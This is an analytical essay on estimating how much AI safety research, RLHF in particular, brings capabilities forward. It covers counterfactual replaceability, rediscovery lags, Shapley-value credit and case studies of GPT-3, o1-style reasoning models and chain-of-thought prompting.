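# "Someone else would have found it anyway": estimating how far safety research brings AI capabilities forward

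## The argument that someone else would have found it anyway

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of its results also make those systems more useful, and researchers then have to choose what to do with those results. Suppose a safety team at an AI company develops a training method that makes models follow their users' intentions more faithfully. Models trained with it also answer questions better, need less careful prompting and would be easier to sell. If the team publishes the method, safety researchers elsewhere can check it and build on it, but so can every company trying to build more powerful systems, including companies the team considers careless.

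One argument for publishing is that other researchers would soon have found the method anyway, so releasing it changes little. A team that accepts this without checking is assuming that publication does almost no harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on how alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might help people who want to misuse AI, recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of such risks. Anyone who writes one has to address this argument, because the risk a paper adds depends on what others would have known without it.

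### Basic terms

A capability spillover occurs when research done for safety reasons increases what AI systems can do or how much they are used commercially. Estimating that increase requires a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the team had not done the work, or had not published it. These two counterfactuals can give different estimates. A team that has already finished its method is deciding only whether to publish, so in its counterfactual the method still exists and is used inside one company.

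Replaceability is the degree to which others would have supplied the same result, or one good enough to take its place, since a replacement may come later or be worse. The rediscovery lag, *L* = *t*₁ − *t*₀, is the time between the team's publication of the result at *t*₀ and the date *t*₁ when others would have reached it without that publication. The date shift, *D*(*c*) = *T*′(*c*) − *T*(*c*), is how much earlier AI systems reach capability level *c* because of the publication, where *T*(*c*) is the date they reach it with the publication and *T*′(*c*) is the date they reach it without.

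The lag *L* for an idea can differ from the date shift *D* for working systems. A method that becomes useful only in much larger models could have a long lag and almost no date shift, since others may find it before anyone has the hardware to use it. Any figure for *t*₁ or *T*′(*c*) is an estimate, because once the team has published, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Philosophers discussed the argument long before this debate. Jonathan Glover examined the idea that, although it would be better if nobody did a certain sort of thing, it makes no difference if one does it oneself. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a page of notes for an ethics course, illustrates this with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. Writers on ethical careers took up the same idea. MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory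 should recognise making a difference as one important consideration. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced its readers to replaceability to separate a person's direct impact in a job from their true, counterfactual impact. Its later article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) cautioned that anyone who wants to be confident that their impact is low because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation had done for doctors.

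An employer usually fills a vacancy at about the same time whoever takes the job, but if one team does not make a discovery, another may make it years later. The AI debate is mostly about this delay.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Much of that debate concerns one real case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its nearest alternative, supervised fine-tuning. Both start from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with other material of the kind that surrounds such questions on the web.

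Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on good answers that people have written to a range of requests. The model learns to predict these answers token by token, just as it learned from its original text. It receives no reward signal for producing one answer rather than another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as the stage at which a model learns the question-and-answer format and gains the basic ability to follow instructions.

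RLHF trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard method. It began with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, on answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same request, and a separate reward model learned from these rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's alignment team did this work because predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The resulting models were more truthful, and the contractors preferred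 the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model many times its size. This is a very clear case of safety research spilling over into capabilities.

RLHF judges a whole response, while supervised fine-tuning works on one token at a time, and RLHF also shows the model which responses to avoid. Lambert adds that it generalises better across domains but needs more computing power, data and time. The comparison matters because supervised fine-tuning is the obvious candidate for a substitute. If it would have worked nearly as well, the absence of RLHF would have mattered little, even if nobody had rediscovered it. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, held that imitating good examples does work nearly as well. One of his main critics disagreed and said this was probably the crux of their disagreement. Their exchange soon turned to dollars of investment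 and weeks of acceleration.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Someone else would have found it anyway" can mean that the work changed nothing, that it changed only when things happened, or that its effect was small compared with the efforts of everyone else in the field. People often treat these claims as one, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The no-change claim holds only if others were ready at the same time with the same result or an equally good substitute, and the publication drew no extra money or interest into the field. It is hard to find anyone who defends this. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a critique from the alignment company Conjecture, lists the someone-else argument as a dangerous one, and describes it as the claim that pushing capabilities doesn't matter much if others are likely to do the same or similar work shortly after.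 Even this version, written by an opponent of the argument, allows for a delay and some effect.

A critic of Christiano's RLHF work argued that it was neutral if people would have developed RLHF without any safety motive, and harmful if they would not have, because it made AI more capable. Christiano rejected the first claim, replying that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that in most of science and engineering, speeding things up is the main kind of effect that anything has. To the second, he replied that most things have some negative effects, which should be weighed quantitatively against the positive ones.

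He did defend the timing claim. He thought RLHF was always going to happen sooner or later, and that the benefit of doing it early was an earlier start on the harder problems that come after it. He also said it matters to do things "in a different way", since early work could push people towards a cleaner and more flexible method than the makeshift ones they might otherwise adopt. If the first good method becomes the standard, the field does not return to the path it would have taken when a rival method arrives later, and a lag measured in months misses that part of the effect.

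Conjecture mainly replies that people assume too short a lag. Markets approach efficiency only when many people with the relevant information compete, and machine learning had few cutting-edge researchers and, before ChatGPT, little market pressure. Conjecture allows that something as easy to find as RLHF might have appeared eventually, but warns researchers against assuming that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone. The warning seems right, since people who have spent years on an idea can't easily judge how obvious it is to others. But it concerns only the length of the lag and doesn't refute the timing claim itself.

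The small-share claim rests on different grounds. Christiano's general expectation was that safety research contributes only a small part of total capabilities progress. Few people do it, they are not trying to accelerate anything, and each additional researcher working at the same time adds less than the one before. In a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* he turned this into a simple model with three quantities:

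- *A* is the share of all AI researchers who work on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that humanity would not recover from.
- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities as a by-product, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month.

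In one month, the safety researchers advance their own field by a month and capabilities by roughly *A* × *B* months, so the ratio of harm to benefit is about *A* × *B* × *C*. Christiano thought the most substantive disagreement was over *B*, which he believed the wider safety community set much higher than he did.

This product has no term for replaceability, so the model's estimate would be the same even if nobody else could ever have found the results. Evidence about how quickly others rediscover results therefore neither supports nor refutes the model. The model also describes an average, and a team with one unusually useful method may be far from it. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case can overturn the general expectation.

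Conjecture objects that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. The safety benefits would add up too, and in Christiano's model the ratio of the two stays the same however many people act. The objection is stronger against a researcher who considers only the harm and dismisses it because one person's share is negligible.

### The size of a harm

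In a comment on the same critique, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, said Conjecture had wrongly presented the someone-else argument as a reason for advancing capabilities. Shah wrote that "it is an argument that the negative effect is small in magnitude", and that nobody could reasonably use it to advocate pure capabilities work.

To see his point, suppose the team's method in the opening case made models more capable and did nothing for safety. Proof that others were about to find it would show that publishing does little damage, but it would give the team no reason to publish, because silence would do even less. The reason has to come from the benefit to safety, and critics say the same argument shrinks that benefit too.

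Shah did find positive arguments for speeding up capabilities among safety researchers. The main one concerns overhang, unused capability that existing models or hardware already allow and that someone could release suddenly. On this view, it is better to bring out such capability early, while people still have time to adjust. He later added two more arguments, that advanced AI had better come before geopolitics gets worse, as it may, and that advanced AI could help with the world's other dangers. All three are arguments that earlier is better, so they are in tension with the someone-else argument. Anyone who believes an early arrival is good should be disappointed to learn that others would have brought it about just as soon.

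Conjecture replied that its biggest worry was deliberate acceleration rather than spillovers from safety work, although it had a policy on hazardous information because of those spillovers. In a case like the team's, then, both sides accept that a spillover does some harm, but they disagree about how much.

### The steps of an estimate

Shah and Christiano both asked Conjecture to put numbers on its claims. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Conjecture replied to Shah that more equations would be a poor use of its time because nobody has a sufficiently detailed model of how AI progress works. That is a fair warning about precision, but any judgement that a spillover is large or small also depends on a model. Making an estimate takes seven steps, and it at least states the assumptions so that others can dispute them.

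1. Choose the comparison. The estimator decides whether the alternative is that the team never did the work, did it and kept it private, or published it later, and what everyone else does meanwhile. The output is a description of the counterfactual, including any likely substitute.

2. Estimate the rediscovery lag. The evidence includes who else was working on the problem and how much they stood to gain from solving it. The output is a length of time, preferably a range with probabilities attached.

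3. Identify the beneficiaries. A frontier leader, a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far, may already have the idea. A fast follower, which reaches the leader's level some months later, may not. The output is a list of the developers who gain from publication and what each of them gains.

4. Convert the earlier idea into an earlier capability. This depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace of progress. Shah proposed a simple rule for a field that grows exponentially: estimate how long everyone else would have needed to make the same amount of progress, and that is how much sooner later milestones arrive. The output is a date shift.

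5. Count the attention effect, which is what a publication changes by drawing interest, money, people or legitimacy, apart from its technical content. The output is a further date shift, and it can be larger than the technical one.

6. Put a value on the time. A month may cost more or less depending on when it falls and what people would have done with it. The output is a cost in the same unit as the expected safety benefit.

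7. Check for consistency. The estimator applies the same counterfactual and the same lag to the safety benefit as to the harm. The output is a net result, or the discovery that the earlier steps treated the two sides differently.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a mistake in the comparison carries into every later step. If the team in the opening example compares publication with a world without the method, it will attribute to publication gains that its own company would have had anyway. But the team may not need much precision at every step. If the estimated harm is still well below the safety benefit with the longest plausible lag, a generous allowance for attention, and the same discount applied to both, a better estimate of the lag would not change the decision.

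## Choosing the comparison and dividing the credit

Estimating what a piece of research changed starts with deciding what to imagine removing from history, such as one researcher, one paper, a team or a whole line of research. This choice can matter more than any later measurement.

### What to remove

The history of RLHF shows how much depends on this. Christiano began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Geoffrey Irving joined the same year. He also wanted to start with RLHF, and was more convinced than Christiano that it should be studied in language models. In 2018 Irving started the larger team that finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team.

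If we remove only Christiano, Irving can still start the project, perhaps with some delay. If we remove the team, we also lose Irving and the infrastructure the team built for working with language models. Removing a single paper probably changes less, because its authors still know what they found and can write it up later. If we remove every attempt to train models on human judgements, nobody is left to rediscover anything, so the someone-else argument fails by construction.

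People who disagree about the size of an effect may be imagining the world without different things. When Christiano guessed at his own effect on AI progress, he counted his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. His critic Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after Christiano had left, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Both could be right, even if Christiano's figure is small and Habryka's is large. It is sensible to remove whatever the decision controls, which is one person for a researcher considering a job, a research line for a funder considering a field, and the act of publishing for a team with a finished paper.

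For the team with a finished paper, the estimate also depends on how long the method would stay secret without publication, since people can take it with them to a new employer. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT, and that its staff were largely the same people. If a method's developers are likely to change employers, withholding the paper delays the method's spread less than it seems to.

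How well a substitute replaces a method depends on which effect is being measured. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. Another participant in the exchange guessed that the two methods differ only modestly in producing good answers but more in avoiding bad ones, which matter a great deal when a company decides whether to release a product. If that is right, supervised fine-tuning is a good replacement when we measure the quality of typical answers, but a worse one for commercial use.

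Christiano also said that if people never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. So the estimator should look for the date of the first method good enough for the purpose, even if it uses a different idea.

The estimate also depends on what the displaced people do instead. Christiano said the most compelling argument against his own impact was that most follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3-generation models. His team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better at small scale. Under that comparison, the other safety research the team gave up counts against the RLHF work.

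When a team does something first, the people who would otherwise have done it can work on something else. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example from charity. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on distributing bed nets. If it hadn't, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, which it now spends on something half as valuable. The foundation's effect is therefore $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000, or $750,000. Similarly, if a rival lab had three months of work left before finding a method, publishing the method frees three months of that lab's researchers' time, some of which may go into other ways of making models more capable.

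### Replacements who share the same worry

Most estimates are based on a scenario in which the team disappears and everyone else stays as they were. Philosophers usually read counterfactuals this way too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, David Lewis's standard interpretation holds the past fixed until about the time of the event, changes the event, and traces what follows. On this reading, other researchers keep the motives they had.

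A team that gives up a project because it is dangerous has usually been persuaded by an argument, and the same argument may persuade the people who would have replaced the team. Replacement is correlated when whatever stops the first team also makes its replacements more likely to stop.

Habryka raised this against one of Christiano's main examples. Christiano doubted that nobody else would have done RLHF, and pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and in Christiano's view would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also had safety motives. He guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. He thought RLHF teams at other organisations,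 beyond Christiano's influence, would have been better evidence. Christiano answered, "I think John wants to make useful stuff, so I doubt this."

They disagree about Schulman's motives, which outsiders can't settle. But how far Schulman counts as a replacement for Christiano also depends on the comparison. If Christiano had left the field for private reasons, Schulman's motives would have been unchanged and he would count as a full replacement. If safety researchers had agreed that RLHF was harmful, he might count for much less. Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF was removing commercial obstacles, so the second comparison was a natural one for him.

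Correlation between labs can make it much more likely that nobody finds a method. Suppose, for illustration, that three other labs each have a 50% chance of finding it within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if there is a 30% chance that the argument that stopped the first team also stops all three labs, the probability rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125, or about 39%.

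Correlation can also work in the other direction. A purely commercial lab that hears that a method removes an obstacle to selling AI has a reason to adopt it. The counterfactual therefore differs depending on whether a team holds back quietly or publicly explains why, and the estimator should say which case applies.

### Two cases of a ten-week advance

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison, removing contributions one at a time can give strange totals. For example, a training method (A) and a system for collecting human ratings (B) might together bring some level of capability forward by ten weeks.

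In the first case both teams are necessary, so removing either A or B loses all ten weeks. Each team therefore made a ten-week difference, and their credits sum to twenty weeks even though the total is only ten. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives an everyday example, in which a debater wins because two of three judges vote for him. The debater and both of those judges are each responsible for the whole victory.

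In the second case, A and B are rival methods that do the same job, so either is enough. Removing one loses nothing because the other remains. The credits therefore sum to zero, even though the field gained ten weeks. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. A result like this is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it.

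The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides a total among contributors so that the shares always add up. It imagines the contributors arriving one after another, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Write *v*(*S*) for the weeks gained when only the contributions in the group *S* exist. With two contributors, A comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so A's share is

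½ [*v*(A) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)].

When both are necessary, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10, or five weeks. When either is enough, it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, also five weeks. The same calculation gives B five weeks in each case.

| Weeks | Both necessary | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gained with A and B | 10 | 10 |
| Gained with only one of them | 0 | 10 |
| Lost by removing A | 10 | 0 |
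| Lost by removing B | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of the two losses | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 |

In practice, rival teams seldom finish at the same time. Suppose A alone would bring capabilities forward by ten weeks. B's team is four weeks behind, so B alone would bring them forward by six weeks, and A and B together by ten. Removing A now loses four weeks, which is B's lag. The Shapley values are seven weeks for A and three for B.

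In research, B's team may well have read A's paper and stopped looking. Philosophers call this preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire after seeing the first pull the trigger. The Shapley value is a poor record of who actually did what, because it depends only on what each group of contributors could have achieved. It gives B's team the same share whether the team finished its work or dropped it.

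The shares also depend on how we count the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government vaccination programme. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, although without the charity 500,000 fewer people would still be vaccinated. Similarly, if B's contribution requires nine separate teams, A's share of the ten weeks drops from five to one.

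*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the Shapley value to divide the credit for AI progress between scaling (larger models and datasets) and better algorithms, because the two interact and the study's model offered no simple way to separate their effects. Scaling received 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%, depending heavily on which models were compared. Algorithms received about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 successor, but only about 5% between a 2018 transformer (the design behind today's language models) and GPT-2 a year later.

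*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that two innovations, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the algorithmic gains from 2017 to 2023, though this rests on extrapolation. The value of both depends on how much computing power is available, so it is hard to divide the credit between the ideas and the hardware. Neither study can be used to estimate RLHF's share, because both concern pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and RLHF comes later.

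### What to do and who is responsible

A team deciding whether to publish wants to know how the world will differ if it does. Removal measures that difference, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit. Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission, which Philosophy Now reprints, shows how choosing the option with the larger share of credit can lead to a worse result. Four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you join and the four of you split the credit equally, your share is twenty-five lives, which looks better than ten. But the total saved would be a hundred and ten if you went elsewhere and only a hundred if you joined.

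Sempere nevertheless recommends using Shapley values to make decisions. His main example has two donors with $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each donor's removal credit is 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximize removal credit produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximize Shapley value fund the separate projects and produce 20.

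The example shows less than Sempere suggests. If one donor has already committed to a separate project, the other's $1,000 would achieve nothing in the joint one, so removal correctly favors a second separate project. If one has already paid into the joint project, the other adds 15 units by completing it and only 10 by funding a separate project. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that a committed payment should count as background, in which case the two methods agree. They give different answers when both choices are still open, and the donors' real problem then is that they need to decide together.

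The same problem arises with publication. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2 and release it freely, with the first release causing all the damage, −10 million units. Removing any one person changes nothing, so each can say that their release did no harm. Each person's Shapley value is −1 million. Zero is the right figure for one person who knows that the other nine will go ahead, but it is plainly wrong for the ten discussing a common rule or for anyone judging them afterwards.

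In such cases, Parfit looked at the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the harm by acting differently. On his view, the members of that group act wrongly, but anyone who acted only because the harm was coming anyway is excused. A team that relies on the someone-else argument can therefore ask whether it would still have published if nobody else had been close to the same result. If it would have, the rival's existence is a poor excuse, even if it means that publishing made little practical difference.

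*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) measures responsibility by how far a person was from being decisive, and the resulting figures need not sum to a fixed total. If at least *k* other changes are needed before a person's action would decide the outcome, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the figures for an election. After a 6–5 win, each winning voter has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. After an 11–0 win, each has 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. In the ten-week example, each team has responsibility 1 when both contributions are necessary and 1/2 when either is enough. A potential cause that was preempted by another has no responsibility, so this measure suits the case of the team that stopped looking, where the Shapley value fits less well.

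Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. Suppose a team thought it equally likely that a rival had already completed an equivalent method and that no one had. Its responsibility would be ½ in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame would be the average, 0.75, whether or not the rival actually had the method. If a team guessed wrong about its rivals in good faith, its blame therefore doesn't depend on whether it caused a long delay or none.

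### Checking that the effects add up

A large estimate for one cause may be too high if many other causes could be given equally large ones. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano objected that if other causes were credited at the same rate, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. The other causes he listed included OpenAI's existence, leadership decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers.

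Later in the exchange, Christiano corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A hundred independent causes that each typically move investment by $10 billion up or down produce the same total, because each has a variance of 10², or 100. The sizes of their effects can therefore add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation in investment, without contradiction.

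This makes the check more lenient but still useful. Suppose an estimator thinks a capability could typically have arrived 50 weeks earlier or later, and can name 60 independent influences at least as important as the method under study. The method's typical effect can then be at most about 6.5 weeks (50/√60). If the effect were 20 weeks, either the date was much less predictable than the estimator believes, or most of the 60 influences were less important than they seemed.

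The check is limited because the variances of causes that tend to occur together, such as OpenAI's existence and ChatGPT's release, don't simply add. It also gives little weight to events that were almost certain to happen. If an event with probability *p* shifts the date by *D* weeks, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² to the variance. For a ten-week shift, that is 25 if the event was as likely as not but only about 1 if it was 99% certain, even though removing the event would shift the date by ten weeks in both cases. If RLHF was certain to come, as Christiano thought, whether it would ever exist explains almost none of the variation, so the check should use the uncertainty about when it would arrive.

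## Estimating how soon others would have found the idea

After choosing a comparison, the estimator must estimate the rediscovery lag. The usual shortcut is to use the time rivals took to match an earlier result, but those rivals had nearly always heard about the result first.

### Copying, reproducing and rediscovering

Suppose the safety team in the opening example publishes its training method in full. A rival lab reads the paper, writes the code and trains its own model. The time this takes is the copying lag, and it depends mostly on engineers, data and computing power.

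If the team instead announces its results and keeps the method secret, rivals have to work out the method themselves, but they know that some method works, roughly what it does and that customers like it. So a manager who would have refused the computing budget a month earlier may now approve it. The reproduction lag is the time rivals need to work out the method after such an announcement.

The rediscovery lag applies when rivals have heard nothing about the idea. Someone at a rival lab has to think of it, choose it over everything else the lab could try, and keep going when early attempts fail, without knowing that it can work.

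Only the rediscovery lag measures replaceability. A rival that catches up three months after an announcement might have needed four months or four years without it. Yet most of the available data concern copying and reproduction, because the results that can be dated are usually ones that somebody announced. These data still show which labs had the people and hardware to do the work. They also suggest a minimum for the rediscovery lag, since a lab that needed three months with the news would probably not have been faster without it. And they can help a team choose between publishing its method and announcing only its results.

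### GPT-3 and its followers

The most careful data on how long other developers take to catch up are about GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released to approved researchers 23 months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months.

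The 23 months are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Meta's project needed about 78 days to produce a trained model, and Meta published the paper about four months later. For most of the remaining time, labs that could have afforded a copy preferred to build something larger or different, which brings more attention than a replica. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, wanted a copy but couldn't get enough processors. Waiting also made copying cheaper. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million in computing power and Meta's about $1.7 million, partly because Meta had better chips.

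Gopher is more informative, because DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. Because GPT-3 supplied that insight, the seven months measure how fast a strong lab moved after seeing the result, not how long it would have taken to reach the insight on its own.

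Even the seven-month figure depends on which dates we compare. It runs from the publication of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training at DeepMind. The gap is 14 months if we compare when each lab finished training, and 19 months if we compare when each published. By Cottier's best guess, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published the paper about four months earlier than it did. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but published a year later, about nine months later than necessary. Both labs seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

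Because of these delays, a search of the published literature can miss rivals who are close. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a GPT-3-like model, HyperClova, a year after GPT-3. By then DeepMind had had Gopher for about five months, so a team that found no rival papers in early 2021 would have been wrong to conclude that nobody was close.

Cottier also tried to estimate what would have happened without the signal. He began by asking when people in the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Extending the average growth in training compute gave a date 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. Allowing for the fact that the largest models often run well ahead of the average gave two months. A researcher's remark that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early gave 12. He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%:

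0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then lowered the figure to six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He did so partly because a former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising, and partly because the leading labs had been growing more interested in large language models since 2018.

Cottier uses his six-month estimate in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He gives it as the time before another lab would have either built a model with GPT-3's capabilities or found the scaling laws behind it, which are formulas that predict how performance improves with size, data and computing power. He also gives it as the amount by which GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work. But DeepMind took seven months to match GPT-3 after hearing about it, so if the news sped this up by six months, DeepMind would have needed about 13 without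 it. Another lab might have found the scaling laws sooner, but 13 months looks like the better central estimate for a working model of GPT-3's quality. The evidence narrows the answer so little that 13 months is still within Cottier's interval.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his new colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for use in alignment research. He said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Some of the people most likely to replace OpenAI's work were therefore interested in safety themselves, so this may be another case of correlated replacement.

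### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI published GPT-3's design along with its results. It was much less open about o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. o1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more reasoning time. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. The timing of the releases that followed is therefore closer to a measure of the reproduction lag.

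| Date | Developer and model | Form of release | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | Preview | 2 |
| November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | Preview, open weights | 2½ |
| December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental version | 3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Open weights and a paper on the method | 4 |
| January 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | Product and a paper on the method | 4 |
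| February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | Reasoning mode, in beta | 5 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning mode | 5 |

The table compares the models' release dates, not their quality. Keeping the method secret evidently gave OpenAI little extra time, since six other developers offered a reasoning model within about five months. The practice then spread through the industry. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that models at the start of 2025 used such strategies only when prompted, whereas most new ones now use them routinely.

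The table can't show that reasoning models would have come within a few months anyway, because OpenAI had told everyone that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked and kept working with more computing power. A rival could put its best people on the problem without worrying that the approach was a dead end. DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the model's reasoning.

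The date of the first signal is also uncertain. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, so some rivals may have started before o1's release. That would make the true reproduction lag longer than the lag in the table. A lab that released a model ten weeks after o1 had probably been doing related work already, which is some evidence for a short rediscovery lag. The last two rows are even harder to interpret because DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their methods by then, although a month was probably too short for others to make much use of them.

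### Step-by-step prompting

An older form of the same idea had been available for years. Users could get GPT-3 to solve more problems just by making it write out the steps. GPT-3 has no separate memory for intermediate results, but it can read what it has already written. The gain can be large because errors compound across steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a five-step problem from 59% to 95%.

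According to the survey *NN Inner Monologue*, users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, discovered the technique in July 2020. Players found that the model failed at simple multiplication when asked directly, but could often do it when a character in a fictional dialogue worked through the problem.

In an early example, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Zachary Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 explain how to add up a list of numbers recursively and then carry out its own plan. One copy of the model returned the first item of the list and another kept the running total. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and thought any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce his results. A reader who tried got a much worse answer, and Robertson replied that it takes several exchanges to teach the model what the user wants.

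The technique reached the research literature soon afterwards. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) credited Robertson and a Twitter user with getting GPT-3 to break mathematical problems into steps, and described their own prompts that made the model break a problem down before answering. They noted that people had mostly shared such techniques through blogs and social media. The idea became famous only in January 2022, when Google researchers called it chain-of-thought prompting and showed large gains on standard tests. This was 18 months after the first AI Dungeon examples and more than two and a half years before o1.

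In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture uses this case against the someone-else argument. It says that the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, that labs then began training models to reason this way, and that the delay "drastically slowed down progress". Rohin Shah asked why Conjecture believed the delay had this effect. He had reason to ask, because few people could have used the technique in 2020. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, it seems to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters, and hardly any lab had one. Even if everyone had known about the technique immediately, most would have had to wait for a suitable model.

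The idea was easy to find, and hobbyists found it within about two months of GPT-3's publication. If any one of these early users had kept quiet, the loss would probably have been small. *NN Inner Monologue* also mentions later "rediscoveries" by EleutherAI and several academic groups, but those groups may already have heard of the technique, because GPT-3 enthusiasts had discussed it widely by then. It took much longer for a major lab to notice the idea, test it properly and build it into training.

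An estimate of harm depends on when developers able to use the idea would otherwise have taken it seriously. A safety team at a well-known lab can't show that its paper is harmless by pointing to an old forum thread with the same idea. If developers had ignored the thread, the paper's careful tests and the lab's reputation could still bring the idea into use a year early. For each earlier version of a result, the estimator should therefore check whether anyone with the means to use it was paying attention.

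### Simultaneous discoveries in science

AI offers only a few cases, so it makes sense to look for a more general rate in the history of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They took the list as evidence that inventions depend more on the state of a culture's knowledge than on any particular genius. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that other researchers would have made many of the discoveries now credited to one person if they had not read about the result and stopped.

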